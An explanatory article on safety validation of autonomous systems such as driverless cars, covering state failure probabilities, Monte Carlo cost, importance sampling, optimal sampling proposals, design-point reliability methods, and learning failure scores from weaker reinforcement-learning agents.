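# Predicting an autonomous system's failures by estimating where failure is most probable

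## States, failures and the cost of finding them by simulation

Safety validation means checking whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft collision-avoidance system, behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in operation. Tests on real roads and in real airspace are slow and can hurt people, so engineers do much of the work in simulation, running the system many times in a computer model of its surroundings and looking for runs that end in failure. Well-designed systems rarely fail, so nearly every run ends safely and adds little to what the engineers already know, and finding failures can take a very large number of runs. To reduce that number, engineers can estimate how probable failure is from each situation the system can be in, and concentrate the simulations where that probability is highest. The same estimates can trigger a warning while the real system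 is running.

Formal verification, the main alternative, uses knowledge of a system's internals to prove that no failure exists. It has to consider every possible execution, and it has trouble with large systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore concentrates on *black-box* testing, in which testers run the system and observe it without using its inner workings. A large neural network usually counts as a black box even for the people who built it, because they can't reason about its millions of weights even though they have them. Other systems are treated as black boxes for commercial reasons. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ship navigation software in a simulator built from compiled components,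 a format that hides each supplier's algorithms from the other users.

### A car approaching a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car driving at 25 miles per hour towards a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road. A pedestrian starts walking from a point two or four metres short of the middle of the car's lane. The car's sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error, a filter smooths the measurements, and a driving rule sets the car's acceleration. Under this rule, the car brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone still off it.

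A *state*, written s, is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, detailed enough to simulate what happens next. In the crosswalk case, it includes the positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrian. It also includes the filter's current estimates, because the car's next move depends on them. Some simulators hide part of the state from the tester. Koren and colleagues get around this by controlling every random input. The list of inputs since the start of the simulation then identifies the state, because replaying the list always reproduces that state.

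Those random inputs are the *disturbances*. At each time step the pedestrian contributes six numbers, which are the two components of its acceleration, of the error in its measured position and of the error in its measured velocity. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run, simulated or real. A *failure event* is an outcome that meets a stated criterion for failure, here a collision. The criterion has to be exact enough for a program to apply it. For two aircraft, one criterion in the survey by Corso and colleagues is that they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

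The *nominal distribution*, p, gives the assumed frequencies of situations and disturbances in real operation. Koren and colleagues drew all six numbers from bell curves centred on zero, so their pedestrian holds a steady course on average. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a car turning left across traffic. In each 0.18-second time step, another driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01, and switches the turn signal on or off with probability 0.001. The researchers chose these figures themselves because they had no driving data to fit.

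Every simulated failure rate depends on such choices. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the error in a simulated failure rate into statistical error, error from differences between the simulated and real systems, and error from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. More runs reduce only the statistical error.

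The crosswalk car can fail in more than one way. Its driving rule may ignore a pedestrian on the kerb who then steps off quickly, or sensor error may make the car misjudge where the pedestrian is. Each is a *failure mode*, a group of failures that come about in a similar way and are separated from other groups by safe situations. (Reliability engineers use the term slightly differently, for a description of how a fault shows itself.) *Coverage* is the extent to which a test samples every failure mode that contributes to the overall failure rate. A test can produce thousands of collisions and still have poor coverage if they all belong to one mode.

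### The failure probability of a state

The *failure probability of a state*, f(s), is the probability that a run starting in or passing through s ends in failure. The *overall failure probability*, μ, is the average of f(s) over the situations the system will meet in operation. Regulators and the public care about μ, and the targets for it are small, such as the 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects cited by He and colleagues.

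Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer compute f from a recursion with three cases:

- f(s) = 1 if s is a failure state;
- f(s) = 0 if s is an end state without failure;
- f(s) = Σ p(x | s) f(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over the possible disturbances x, and s′ is the state that x leads to.

In the last case, the probability of failure from s is an average over the possible next disturbances. Each disturbance takes the run to a next state s′, from which it fails with probability f(s′), and the average weights f(s′) by the probability of that disturbance. This is valid because a state, by definition, contains everything that matters for the future, so how the run reached s′ does not affect its chance of failure.

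A toy system small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. A marker moves along positions 0 to 10. Position 0 is a safe end and position 10 is failure. From anywhere in between, the marker steps up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. The recursion becomes

f(i) = 0.3 f(i+1) + 0.7 f(i−1), with f(0) = 0 and f(10) = 1.

Rearranging it shows that each increase, f(i+1) − f(i), is 7/3 times the one before. Adding up the increases gives

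f(i) = ((7/3)^i − 1) / ((7/3)^10 − 1).

So f(1) ≈ 0.00028, f(5) ≈ 0.014 and f(9) ≈ 0.43. The value at 9 is consistent with the recursion, since f(8) ≈ 0.18 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.18 ≈ 0.43. Failure is roughly 1,500 times as probable from position 9 as from position 1, although the rules of movement are the same at both. If every run starts at position 1, then μ = f(1).

Solving the recursion exactly requires listing every state, and realistic systems have far too many. In the left-turn study, each vehicle has 900 possible states once position and speed are rounded to 15 values each. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five have about 6 × 10^14. Corso and colleagues solved the five-vehicle scene for pairs of vehicles and trained a neural network to combine the results into an approximation of f. Such an approximation, whether learned or computed, is called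 a *failure score*. It may correctly rank states from most to least dangerous even if its values are not true probabilities.

### What plain simulation costs

*Monte Carlo estimation* needs neither the recursion nor a score. The tester simulates N random situations at their nominal frequencies and divides the number of failures by N. The result is right on average, and the open question is how far a single estimate is likely to stray. Each run counts as 1 with probability μ and as 0 otherwise, so it has variance μ(1 − μ). The average of N independent runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the *relative error*, the typical error of the estimate as a fraction of the true value:

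relative error = √((1 − μ) / (μN)).

When μ is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(μN), where μN is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. For μ = 10^-9, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that this requires about 10^11 runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need about 3,200 years.

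For the toy walk, the cost depends heavily on where the runs begin:

| Starting position | Failure probability | Monte Carlo runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00028 | 359,000 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 6,900 |
| 7 | 0.079 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 130 |

From position 1, seven in ten runs end after a single step down. Almost all the computation goes into confirming that safe situations are safe.

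The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to estimate their death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. It assumed that their rate equaled that of American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to travel 8.8 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 400 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One would expect 96 deaths over that distance. This is close to the 100 failures above because a 20% margin at 95% confidence corresponds to a relative error of about 10%.

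Often a test produces no failures. This still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but less than it may seem to. If the true rate is μ, then N independent runs all end safely with probability (1 − μ)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives about 3/N. Any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, for series of more than 30 patients. A thousand runs without a failure support only the claim that μ is below 0.003, at 95% confidence. In the toy walk from position 1, a thousand runs have a 76% chance of producing no failures, in which case the bound is more than ten times the true rate.

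Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical fleet that never has a fatal accident. The fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which would take their hundred cars about 12.5 years. For the case of zero failures, the survey by Corso and colleagues uses a different bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. This bound is much looser because it doesn't use the fact that the variance is small when μ is small. Showing that μ is below 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs without a failure, compared with 3,000 under the 3/N rule. Both bounds assume that the tester drew the runs independently from the nominal distribution, so a clean record on hand-picked difficult scenarios gives no bound on μ.

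### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures occur

Testers use simulation for three tasks, which the survey by Corso and colleagues defines separately. In *falsification*, they look for any disturbances that make the system fail. In *most-likely failure analysis*, they look for the failing trajectory with the highest probability under p. In *failure probability estimation*, they compute μ.

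One counterexample may be enough for a developer who is repairing a system. For a driverless car, though, a counterexample is often too easy to find, because no car can avoid every possible accident, and an extremely improbable collision is a poor guide to what needs fixing. This is the argument for looking for likely failures. For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues trained a program to choose disturbances that cause a collision while staying as close as possible to what the nominal distribution predicts. Sitorus and colleagues apply the same general method, *adaptive stress testing*, to ships on collision courses. Certification decisions usually depend on μ.

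The answers to these tasks can differ widely even in the toy walk. Starting from position 1, any path that reaches 10 completes the falsification task. The most likely failing path is nine steps up in a row, with probability 0.3^9, or about 0.00002, which is only 7% of μ. Eight other failing paths contain exactly one step down. Each is less probable than the straight climb, but together they contribute more, about 0.000033. Longer paths supply the rest. A tester who used the probability of the most likely failing path as the failure rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of 14.

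### Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

*Rare-event estimation* covers the methods that estimate very small probabilities with far fewer simulations than Monte Carlo needs. *Importance sampling* is the basic one. The tester draws trajectories from a *proposal distribution*, q, which has altered frequencies so that failures come up more often. Each failure then counts for its *importance weight*, p/q, in place of 1. For a trajectory τ the justification is one line of algebra, in which 1[τ fails] equals 1 for a failing trajectory and 0 for any other:

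μ = Σ p(τ) · 1[τ fails] = Σ q(τ) · (p(τ)/q(τ)) · 1[τ fails].

The sum on the right is an average over trajectories from q, so a tester can estimate it by simulating N of them, adding up the weights of those that fail, and dividing by N. A failure that q makes a hundred times too common gets a weight of one hundredth. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that this correction is needed in practice because a tester who has oversampled risky scenarios cannot report the fraction that failed as the real-world failure rate.

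The proposal can be crude. For a version of the crosswalk case, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) doubles the standard deviations of the bell curves for the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors, so that large disturbances occur more often.

In the toy walk, a natural proposal q swaps the two probabilities, so that the marker steps up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. Each step up multiplies a run's weight by 3/7, and each step down multiplies it by 7/3. Every failing path from position 1 has nine more steps up than down, so every failure has the same weight, (3/7)^9, or about 0.00049. About 57% of runs fail under q, and 0.57 × 0.00049 gives the original failure probability of 0.00028. About 75 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with 359,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The runs are longer, averaging about 12 steps instead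 of 2.5, so the total computation falls by a factor of roughly 1,000. Such a convenient proposal is seldom available for real systems, and a badly chosen q can make the estimate noisier than plain Monte Carlo.

The method requires q to be greater than zero wherever failure can occur under p. Suppose the proposal for the walk only steps up. Every run then reaches position 10 in nine steps and has weight 0.3^9, so the estimate is always 0.00002, with no scatter. This is 14 times too low, because the proposal can never produce a failing path that includes a step down. The results contain no sign of the error. In a realistic test, the excluded paths could be an entire failure mode.

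### Where a monitor enters

A *monitor* is a program that scores states, either to choose what to simulate or to warn while the system runs. Both uses rely on an approximation of f, but under different conditions.

Before deployment, the monitor scores the states that simulations reach, and the tester uses the scores to decide where to start new runs, which runs to continue, or which disturbances to make more frequent. The simulator can give the monitor the exact state, including the pedestrian's true position. If the scores are poor, the test takes longer or the estimate of μ becomes noisier, but the importance weights keep the estimate correct on average, provided that q can produce every possible failure.

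During operation there is only one run, and nobody can repeat it with different weights. The monitor has only the car's noisy measurements, and its score must rise while braking can still help. In the toy walk, position 9 has by far the highest failure probability of any position short of failure, but a warning there comes one step before the end. At the crosswalk, an early warning would have to come while the pedestrian is still on the kerb, where the driving rule does not account for them.

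## Which states to rank first, and for what purpose

A tester with a good approximation of f still has to decide which states to simulate, and the best choice depends on the purpose of the simulations. Suppose every run starts in one of four classes of state. Most start in class A, which could be ordinary traffic, and about one in a million starts in class D, a combination of hazards.

| Class | Frequency, p | Failure probability, f | p·f | p·√f |
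|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 10^-6 | 9.9 × 10^-7 | 9.9 × 10^-4 |
| B | 0.01 | 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-4 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 2.2 × 10^-4 |
| D | 10^-6 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10^-7 | 7.1 × 10^-7 |

The p·f column adds up to μ, about 6.15 × 10^-5, or one failure in 16,000 runs. Class D has the highest f, class C the highest p·f and class A the highest p·√f. Each ranking is right for some purpose.

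### The fastest way to find one failure

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) divides the randomness in a test into the starting situation, x, which the tester chooses, and the randomness that follows, which the tester neither controls nor observes. This later randomness can come from the system or its surroundings. The same x can therefore end safely on one run and in failure on the next, so f(x), the probability of failure from x, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

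Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a tester who knows f and wants a failure in as few runs as possible. The best strategy is to start every run from the situation with the largest f. They leave the proof to the reader, and it is short. Let M be the largest value of f, and let T be the number of runs up to and including the first failure. Starting from the best situation every time gives each run a probability M of failing, so T is 1/M on average. Under any other strategy, each run fails with probability at most M, whatever happened in the runs before it. The probability of getting through t runs without a failure is then at least (1 − M)^t, and adding this up over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives

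E[T] = Σ P(T > t) ≥ Σ (1 − M)^t = 1/M.

So no strategy can average fewer than 1/M runs. The tester already knows f, so a safe run is no reason to switch to a different start. In the example, a tester who always starts in class D needs two runs on average. Always starting in class C takes 20, and drawing starts at their nominal frequencies takes about 16,000.

Uesato and colleagues point out that when the score is only approximate, the highest-scoring situation may be hard to find, and its true f may be low. They instead draw n situations from the nominal distribution, run the system from the one with the highest score, and repeat with a fresh draw until a failure occurs. With n = 1,000 and accurate scores, this would take about 31 runs in the four-class example. Most draws contain a class C situation, and hardly any contain one from class D. This search is somewhat slower than always starting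 from the highest-scoring situation overall, but it doesn't depend on a single extreme score, and it finds failures that are more likely to occur in operation.

### Where failures in operation come from

An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know which situations will produce the most failures. The share of failures that start in a class is p·f/μ. Class C accounts for 81% of them, class B for 16%, class A for 1.6% and class D for 0.8%. Halving the failure probability in class C would lower μ by about 41%, while eliminating failures in class D would lower it by less than 1%.

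A ranking by p·f, unlike a ranking by f, depends on how the engineer groups the states. If the engineer splits class C into a hundred equal parts, each part has a p·f of 5 × 10^-7, no higher than class D's. Ranking by p·f is therefore most useful when each class corresponds to something the engineer could fix, such as a blind spot in a sensor.

### Estimating μ with the least variance

Uesato and colleagues show in Proposition 3.2 that the importance-sampling estimate of μ has its lowest variance when the proposal q over starting situations is proportional to p·√f.

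To prove this, let c be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. With its importance weight, the run contributes (p/q)·c to the estimate, and the average contribution is μ. Because c² = c, the average squared contribution of a run that starts at x is (p/q)²·f. Averaging over starts drawn from q and subtracting μ² gives the variance of one run:

V = Σ p²f/q − μ².

Only the sum depends on q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² ≤ (Σ a²)(Σ b²), with equality only when a is proportional to b. Setting a = p√f/√q and b = √q, and using the fact that q adds up to 1, gives

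(Σ p√f)² ≤ Σ p²f/q.

The left side doesn't contain q, so no proposal can bring the sum below it. The two sides are equal when p√f/√q is proportional to √q, so q must be proportional to p√f. The lowest possible variance for one run is therefore (Σ p√f)² − μ².

In the example, Σ p√f is 0.00153, so the variance is 2.34 × 10^-6. The Monte Carlo variance, μ(1 − μ), is 6.15 × 10^-5, which is 26 times as large. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs about 62,000 runs instead of 1.6 million. Class A still receives 65% of those 62,000 runs, although it accounts for only 1.6% of the failures in operation.

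### Why sampling by p·f gains nothing

It is tempting to start runs wherever the real-world failures come from, using q = p·f/μ. Putting this q into the sum above gives

Σ p²f/q = μ Σ p = μ,

so the variance is μ − μ², exactly the same as for Monte Carlo.

| Sampling in proportion to | Runs that fail | Variance of one run |
|---|---|---|
| p (Monte Carlo) | 0.006% | 6.15 × 10^-5 |
| p·√f | 0.77% | 2.34 × 10^-6 |
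| p·f | 4.5% | 6.15 × 10^-5 |

Sampling by p·f produces about 730 times as many failures as Monte Carlo with no reduction in variance, so the number of failures in a test is a poor measure of its accuracy. Class A keeps the variance high because it receives only 1.6% of the runs, and a failure there, though extremely improbable, has a weight of about 61. In a test of 10,000 runs, one such failure would push the estimate to about 100 times the true value. Monte Carlo instead puts 99% of its runs in class A and produces too few failures from class C.

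A more general calculation shows why the two variances match. If q is proportional to p·f^α for some exponent α, the sum becomes

Σ p²f/q = (Σ p·f^α)(Σ p·f^(1−α)).

Swapping α and 1 − α leaves the variance unchanged. Monte Carlo (α = 0) and sampling by p·f (α = 1) therefore have the same variance, and the minimum is at α = 1/2. Setting α to either 1/4 or 3/4 reduces the variance 9.5-fold in the example. Uesato and colleagues leave α adjustable because a learned score is never exact. They suggest that a larger α may work better when the score is too high, and a smaller α when it is too low.

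Monte Carlo and sampling by p·f have equal variance but behave differently in a single test. With 10,000 runs, Monte Carlo has a 54% chance of finding no failures, while sampling by p·f has only about a 0.016% chance of finding a failure from class A. When it finds none from class A, its estimates typically scatter by about 13% around a value slightly below μ, which is less than the 25% typical error of sampling by p·√f. If the scores were known to be exact, many testers might accept that risk.

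The case for p·√f is stronger when the scores may be wrong. Suppose class A fails with probability 10^-4 while its score is still 10^-6. The true μ is then 1.6 × 10^-4, and most of it comes from class A. A 10,000-run test that samples by p·f starts only about 160 runs in class A. There is a 98% chance that none of them fail, in which case the estimate of μ is about 6 × 10^-5. Sampling by p·√f starts about 6,500 runs in class A, and there is a 48% chance that at least one of them fails.

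### Which randomness the tester controls

In the crosswalk simulation, the tester sets every disturbance, so the complete list of disturbances, x, determines the outcome, and f(x) is either 0 or 1. Since √0 = 0 and √1 = 1, p·√f and p·f are both the nominal distribution restricted to failures. Every run drawn from this q fails and has weight μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) points out that nobody can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ. Practical methods try to approximate it instead.

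Sampling by p·f works with full control because the tester can choose which disturbance lists to run within each class. About one in a million of the lists that start in class A lead to failure, and the tester can sample only those. A tester who controls only the start cannot choose the disturbances that follow.

Controlling every random variable in a simulation is often impractical. In *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, Cao and Choe (2018) study a wind turbine simulator that uses more than 8 million random variables to generate wind in each run. They date the best proposal distribution for fully controlled simulations to the 1950s and describe the version for simulations with uncontrolled randomness as recent. *Optimal budget allocation for stochastic simulation with importance sampling* (2022) describes how Choe and colleagues derived that version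 in 2015, before the paper by Uesato and colleagues.

Cao and Choe also give a formula that connects the two cases. They let the tester run the simulator several times from the same x and average the outcomes. With n runs in total, the best proposal is proportional to

p·√(f(1 − f)/n + f²).

The first term under the root reflects the uncontrolled randomness, which repeated runs average out. With n = 1, the expression under the root equals f, so the rule is p·√f. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the rule approaches p·f. It does so slowly when failures are rare. In class A, the first term is larger than the second until n reaches about a million.

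These rules treat all failures as equally bad. Chen and Choe (2017) had already derived the best proposal q for outcomes other than yes or no in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, although Uesato and colleagues later called this an open question. If g is the measured outcome, such as the harm done in a crash, the best q is proportional to p·√E[g² | x], where E[g² | x] is the average of g² over runs from x. For example, suppose two situations are equally common, but one always causes 1 unit of harm and the other causes 100 units with probability 0.01. The average harm is the same in both, but the tester should start ten times as many runs from the second because its outcomes vary more.

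### Ranking and calibration

A score can be useful even if it is far from the true failure probability. Suppose every score in the example is 100 times too low. Class D still has the highest score, so the search for a failure is unaffected. The proposal q doesn't change either, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and the common factor cancels. Uesato and colleagues conclude that, for both purposes, the shape of a score matters more than its magnitude. This matters for their method, which learns scores partly from weaker versions of a system that fail more often. If a weaker version fails in the same situations but 1,000 times as often, its scores are just as good for search and sampling.

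A search only needs the right situation ranked first, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves it unaffected. Sampling, however, depends on the ratios between scores. If a tester unknowingly uses f² as the score, the order is still correct, but taking the square root gives p·f as the proposal, which eliminates the entire gain over Monte Carlo. Smaller errors reduce the gain less. If only class C's score is 100 times too low, variance falls 13-fold instead of 26-fold. In both cases, the weights keep the estimate correct on average.

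An alarm has no such correction. Suppose a collision is 100 times as harmful as an emergency stop, and stopping always prevents the collision. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever f exceeds 0.01, which includes classes C and D. If every score is 100 times too low, the highest is 0.005 and the alarm never sounds. Setting such a threshold requires a *calibrated* score, meaning, for example, that about 1% of situations scored 0.01 end in failure. Any risk stated to a passenger or a regulator must also be calibrated. A ranking is enough for an operator who only wants to review the most dangerous 0.1% of situations, but it doesn't show how dangerous those situations are.

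Calibration alone isn't enough either. A monitor that gives every situation the score μ is perfectly calibrated, since a fraction μ of all situations ends in failure, but it can't distinguish class A from class D.

### The likeliest failure point

Structural engineers have long based their estimates of how likely a bridge or building is to fail on the most probable failing point. They first rescale the uncertain inputs, such as loads and material strengths, so that each follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In these units, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as the distance grows, so the most probable failing point is the one nearest the origin. Engineers call it the *design point*. When f is either 0 or 1, it is the point with the highest p·f.

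*Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) describes how to estimate a failure probability from the design point. The first-order reliability method replaces the true boundary between safety and failure with a flat one through that point. If the point lies at distance β from the origin, the estimate is Φ(−β), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β. For β = 3, this is 0.00135.

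The approximation is good when the boundary is nearly flat and most of the failure probability lies close to the design point. Kinnear and DiazDelaO note that the neighbourhood of this point often contributes a significant share of that probability, particularly when there are few inputs. A single point represents the failure region badly when other parts of the region are about as likely. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a curved boundary with two such points, at distances of 2.91 and 3.09. The true failure probability is 0.00302. Using both points gives an estimate of 0.00282, while using the nearer one alone gives 0.00183.

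Several examples in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) show other ways in which a single point can mislead:

- **Equally near points.** A wavy circular boundary has seven design points, all at distance 3. One of them gives 0.00135, about half the true value of 0.00258.
- **A narrow tip.** On a rapidly oscillating boundary, the nearest point is the tip of a thin failing region. The flat approximation counts the safe gaps beside it as failures, and the estimate is five times too high.
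- **Misleading causes.** With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and failure whenever x₂ exceeds 3 − x₁⁴/33, the nearest point is at x₁ = 0. The boundary is flat there, so x₁ seems to have no influence. Two more regions, centred near x₁ = ±2.84, are almost as close to the origin. A measure that covers the whole failure region attributes 57% of the importance to x₁.
- **A search that finds the wrong point.** In another case, the design point gives an estimate within about 11% of the truth, but a high peak separates it from the origin. Standard searches that follow the slope slide towards a more distant point instead, and the resulting estimate is about 150 times too low.

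The problem can become much worse as the number of inputs grows. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, consider a system that fails whenever its inputs lie beyond a fixed distance from the origin in any direction. Every point on the boundary is then equally likely, so there is no unique design point, and a flat approximation at any boundary point underestimates the failure probability. If the true probability is 10^-6, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 14 with two inputs and about 30,000 with eight.

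Zhang, Xu and Zio likewise describe the design point and its surroundings as less relevant in problems with many inputs. Simulations of autonomous systems usually have many inputs. A 50-step crosswalk run with six inputs per step has 300. Density is highest where all 300 are zero, but a typical run lies about 17 units from that point because there is much more space further out. A failing point can therefore have a high density and still account for almost none of the failures. In the toy walk, the most likely failing path accounted for only 7% of μ.

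Even an accurate design point describes only the edge of the failure region. Broccardo and Royset compare it with a *mean failure point*, which represents the average severity of failure once it has occurred. With a flat boundary at distance 3, the mean failure point lies at 3.28. On other boundaries it can also lie in a different direction, in which case the most likely way to begin failing is a poor guide to a typical failure.

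A more robust approach keeps one point for each part of the failure region. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) use *dominating points*, each of which is typically the most likely failure in its own part of the region. They sample from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each of these points. A single curve centred on the most likely point overall would also make failures common, but occasional samples would still land in the other parts of the region. Because the curve has very low density there, those samples would have enormous weights that dominate the variance.

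## Learning a state's failure probability from few failures

The rankings in the previous section depend on the tester already having a score close to f. Testers usually get one by training a classifier on situations labelled as failed or safe, but a good system produces few failures to learn from. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the median simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its training had taken about 300,000. Collecting a hundred falls would have taken 11 million runs. A tester who could do that many runs would have little need for a score, because a hundred failures are already enough to estimate μ to within about 10%.

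Testers can learn from weaker versions of the system, which fail more often. They can also fit a statistical model to a small number of runs of the system itself and use the model to choose each new run.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues tested agents, programs that choose actions, which had learned by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error over many thousands of runs. An agent fails often early in its training, and the training software can record those failures at almost no extra cost. The method has four steps:

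1. For every training run, record the starting situation x, a description θ of the agent's version, and whether the run failed. Here θ states how far training had progressed and how much random noise the software was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 runs for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for a humanoid.
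3. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from x and θ.
4. Set θ to the values for the final agent, and use the network's output as the failure score of x.

An idealised case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the weakness of the agent. If an early version fails r times as often as the final one, each of its runs yields r times as many failures on average, so the network needs r times fewer runs to learn g. With an early version that fails once in 1,000 runs, a hundred failures cost 100,000 runs instead of 11 million. The network still learns h poorly for the final agent, which has hardly failed. This does no harm to search or sampling, since a factor common to all scores affects neither.

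### When the final agent fails in new ways

Real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly. Suppose half of all race tracks contain a hairpin bend, and training has stopped the agent from crashing at these bends without changing anything else.

| | Tracks with a hairpin | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, f | 0.1 | 10^-4 |
| Final version, f | 10^-6 | 10^-4 |

A score learned only from the early version makes hairpin tracks look 1,000 times as dangerous as the others, although the final agent is 100 times less likely to fail on them. A tester who always runs the highest-scoring track needs a million runs on average to find a failure, while one who picks tracks at random needs about 20,000. Sampling in proportion to p·√f still gives a correct estimate on average, but only 3% of the runs are on tracks without a hairpin, and the variance is 16 times that of plain Monte Carlo.

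Including θ as an input reduces this danger. The hairpin crashes would gradually disappear from the logs later in training, and a network with enough examples can learn that trend. But no network can learn a kind of failure that is absent from the logs, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

They describe two precautions. For the humanoid, they replaced the ordinary network with one that compares a situation with the 32 most similar ones in the log and computes

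score = (b + Σ w over failed neighbours) / (2b + Σ w over all neighbours),

where w measures similarity and b is a learned constant. If nothing in the log is similar, every w is close to zero and the score is 1/2. Unfamiliar situations therefore score highly, and the test visits them. The other precaution is to run plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided test and use its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the cost.

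### Using the score

Uesato and colleagues' search runs the agent from the highest-scoring of n random situations. They used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid, without tuning either number. Increasing n tenfold made the search faster by median factors of 1.7 and 2.4, and reducing n tenfold made it more than four times slower. Evidently, the scores were good enough at the top of the ranking for the search to benefit from a larger n.

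To estimate μ, they need situations drawn in proportion to p·f^α, where α = 1/2 is best if the score is exact. They get them by *rejection sampling*:

1. Draw x from the nominal distribution and accept it with probability f(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
2. Run the agent from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total.
3. Repeat until the agent has completed T runs.
4. Draw many more situations, score them without running the agent, and let Z be the average of f(x)^α.
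5. Estimate μ as Z times the total, divided by T.

The accepted situations follow the proposal q = p·f^α/Z, where Z normalizes the probabilities to sum to 1. Each failure contributes its importance weight p/q, which equals Z/f^α. The estimate is correct on average as long as the score is nonzero wherever failure is possible.

In the four-class example, Z is 0.00153 with α = 1/2, so the tester accepts about one draw in 650. The 62,000 runs in that example would require 40 million scores. The method saves time only if scoring a situation is much faster than simulating it.

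### The driving and humanoid experiments

The driving agent controls a car in the racing simulator TORCS, on a track whose shape is defined by twelve numbers, and fails if the car hits a wall. The humanoid agent controls a jointed body in the physics simulator MuJoCo and has to keep it upright. Each run begins from a different standing pose, and the agent fails if the body's head drops below 0.7 metres. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task and measured the average number of runs each method needed to find a failure.

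| Task | Learned score, median (range) | Random situations, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

In the median driving case, random testing took 2.7 hours and the guided search 1.1 minutes. Training the network added 5 minutes, which still left the guided search 27 times faster. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and the guided search 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, a 61-fold saving. (The appendix gives slightly shorter training times, 4.5 and 50 minutes.)

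A simpler use of the logs is to replay every situation in which the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, and random testing took eleven times as many. One of the five agents had learned to handle all the situations it had failed in during training but not some others, so replay found nothing and the search fell back on random situations. For driving, replay gave no benefit. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures could occur under the test's nominal distribution, and the agents did not fail again in any of those situations.

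The savings were smaller for estimating μ than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate needs a representative sample of every kind of failure. To come within a factor of 3 of the true value with 95% confidence, the guided method needed 750 driving runs and plain Monte Carlo needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The humanoid's Monte Carlo figure is about what theory predicts. At one failure in 110,000 runs, 510,000 runs produce 4.6 failures on average, with a 5% chance of producing one or none, which would make the estimate too low by more than a factor of 3.

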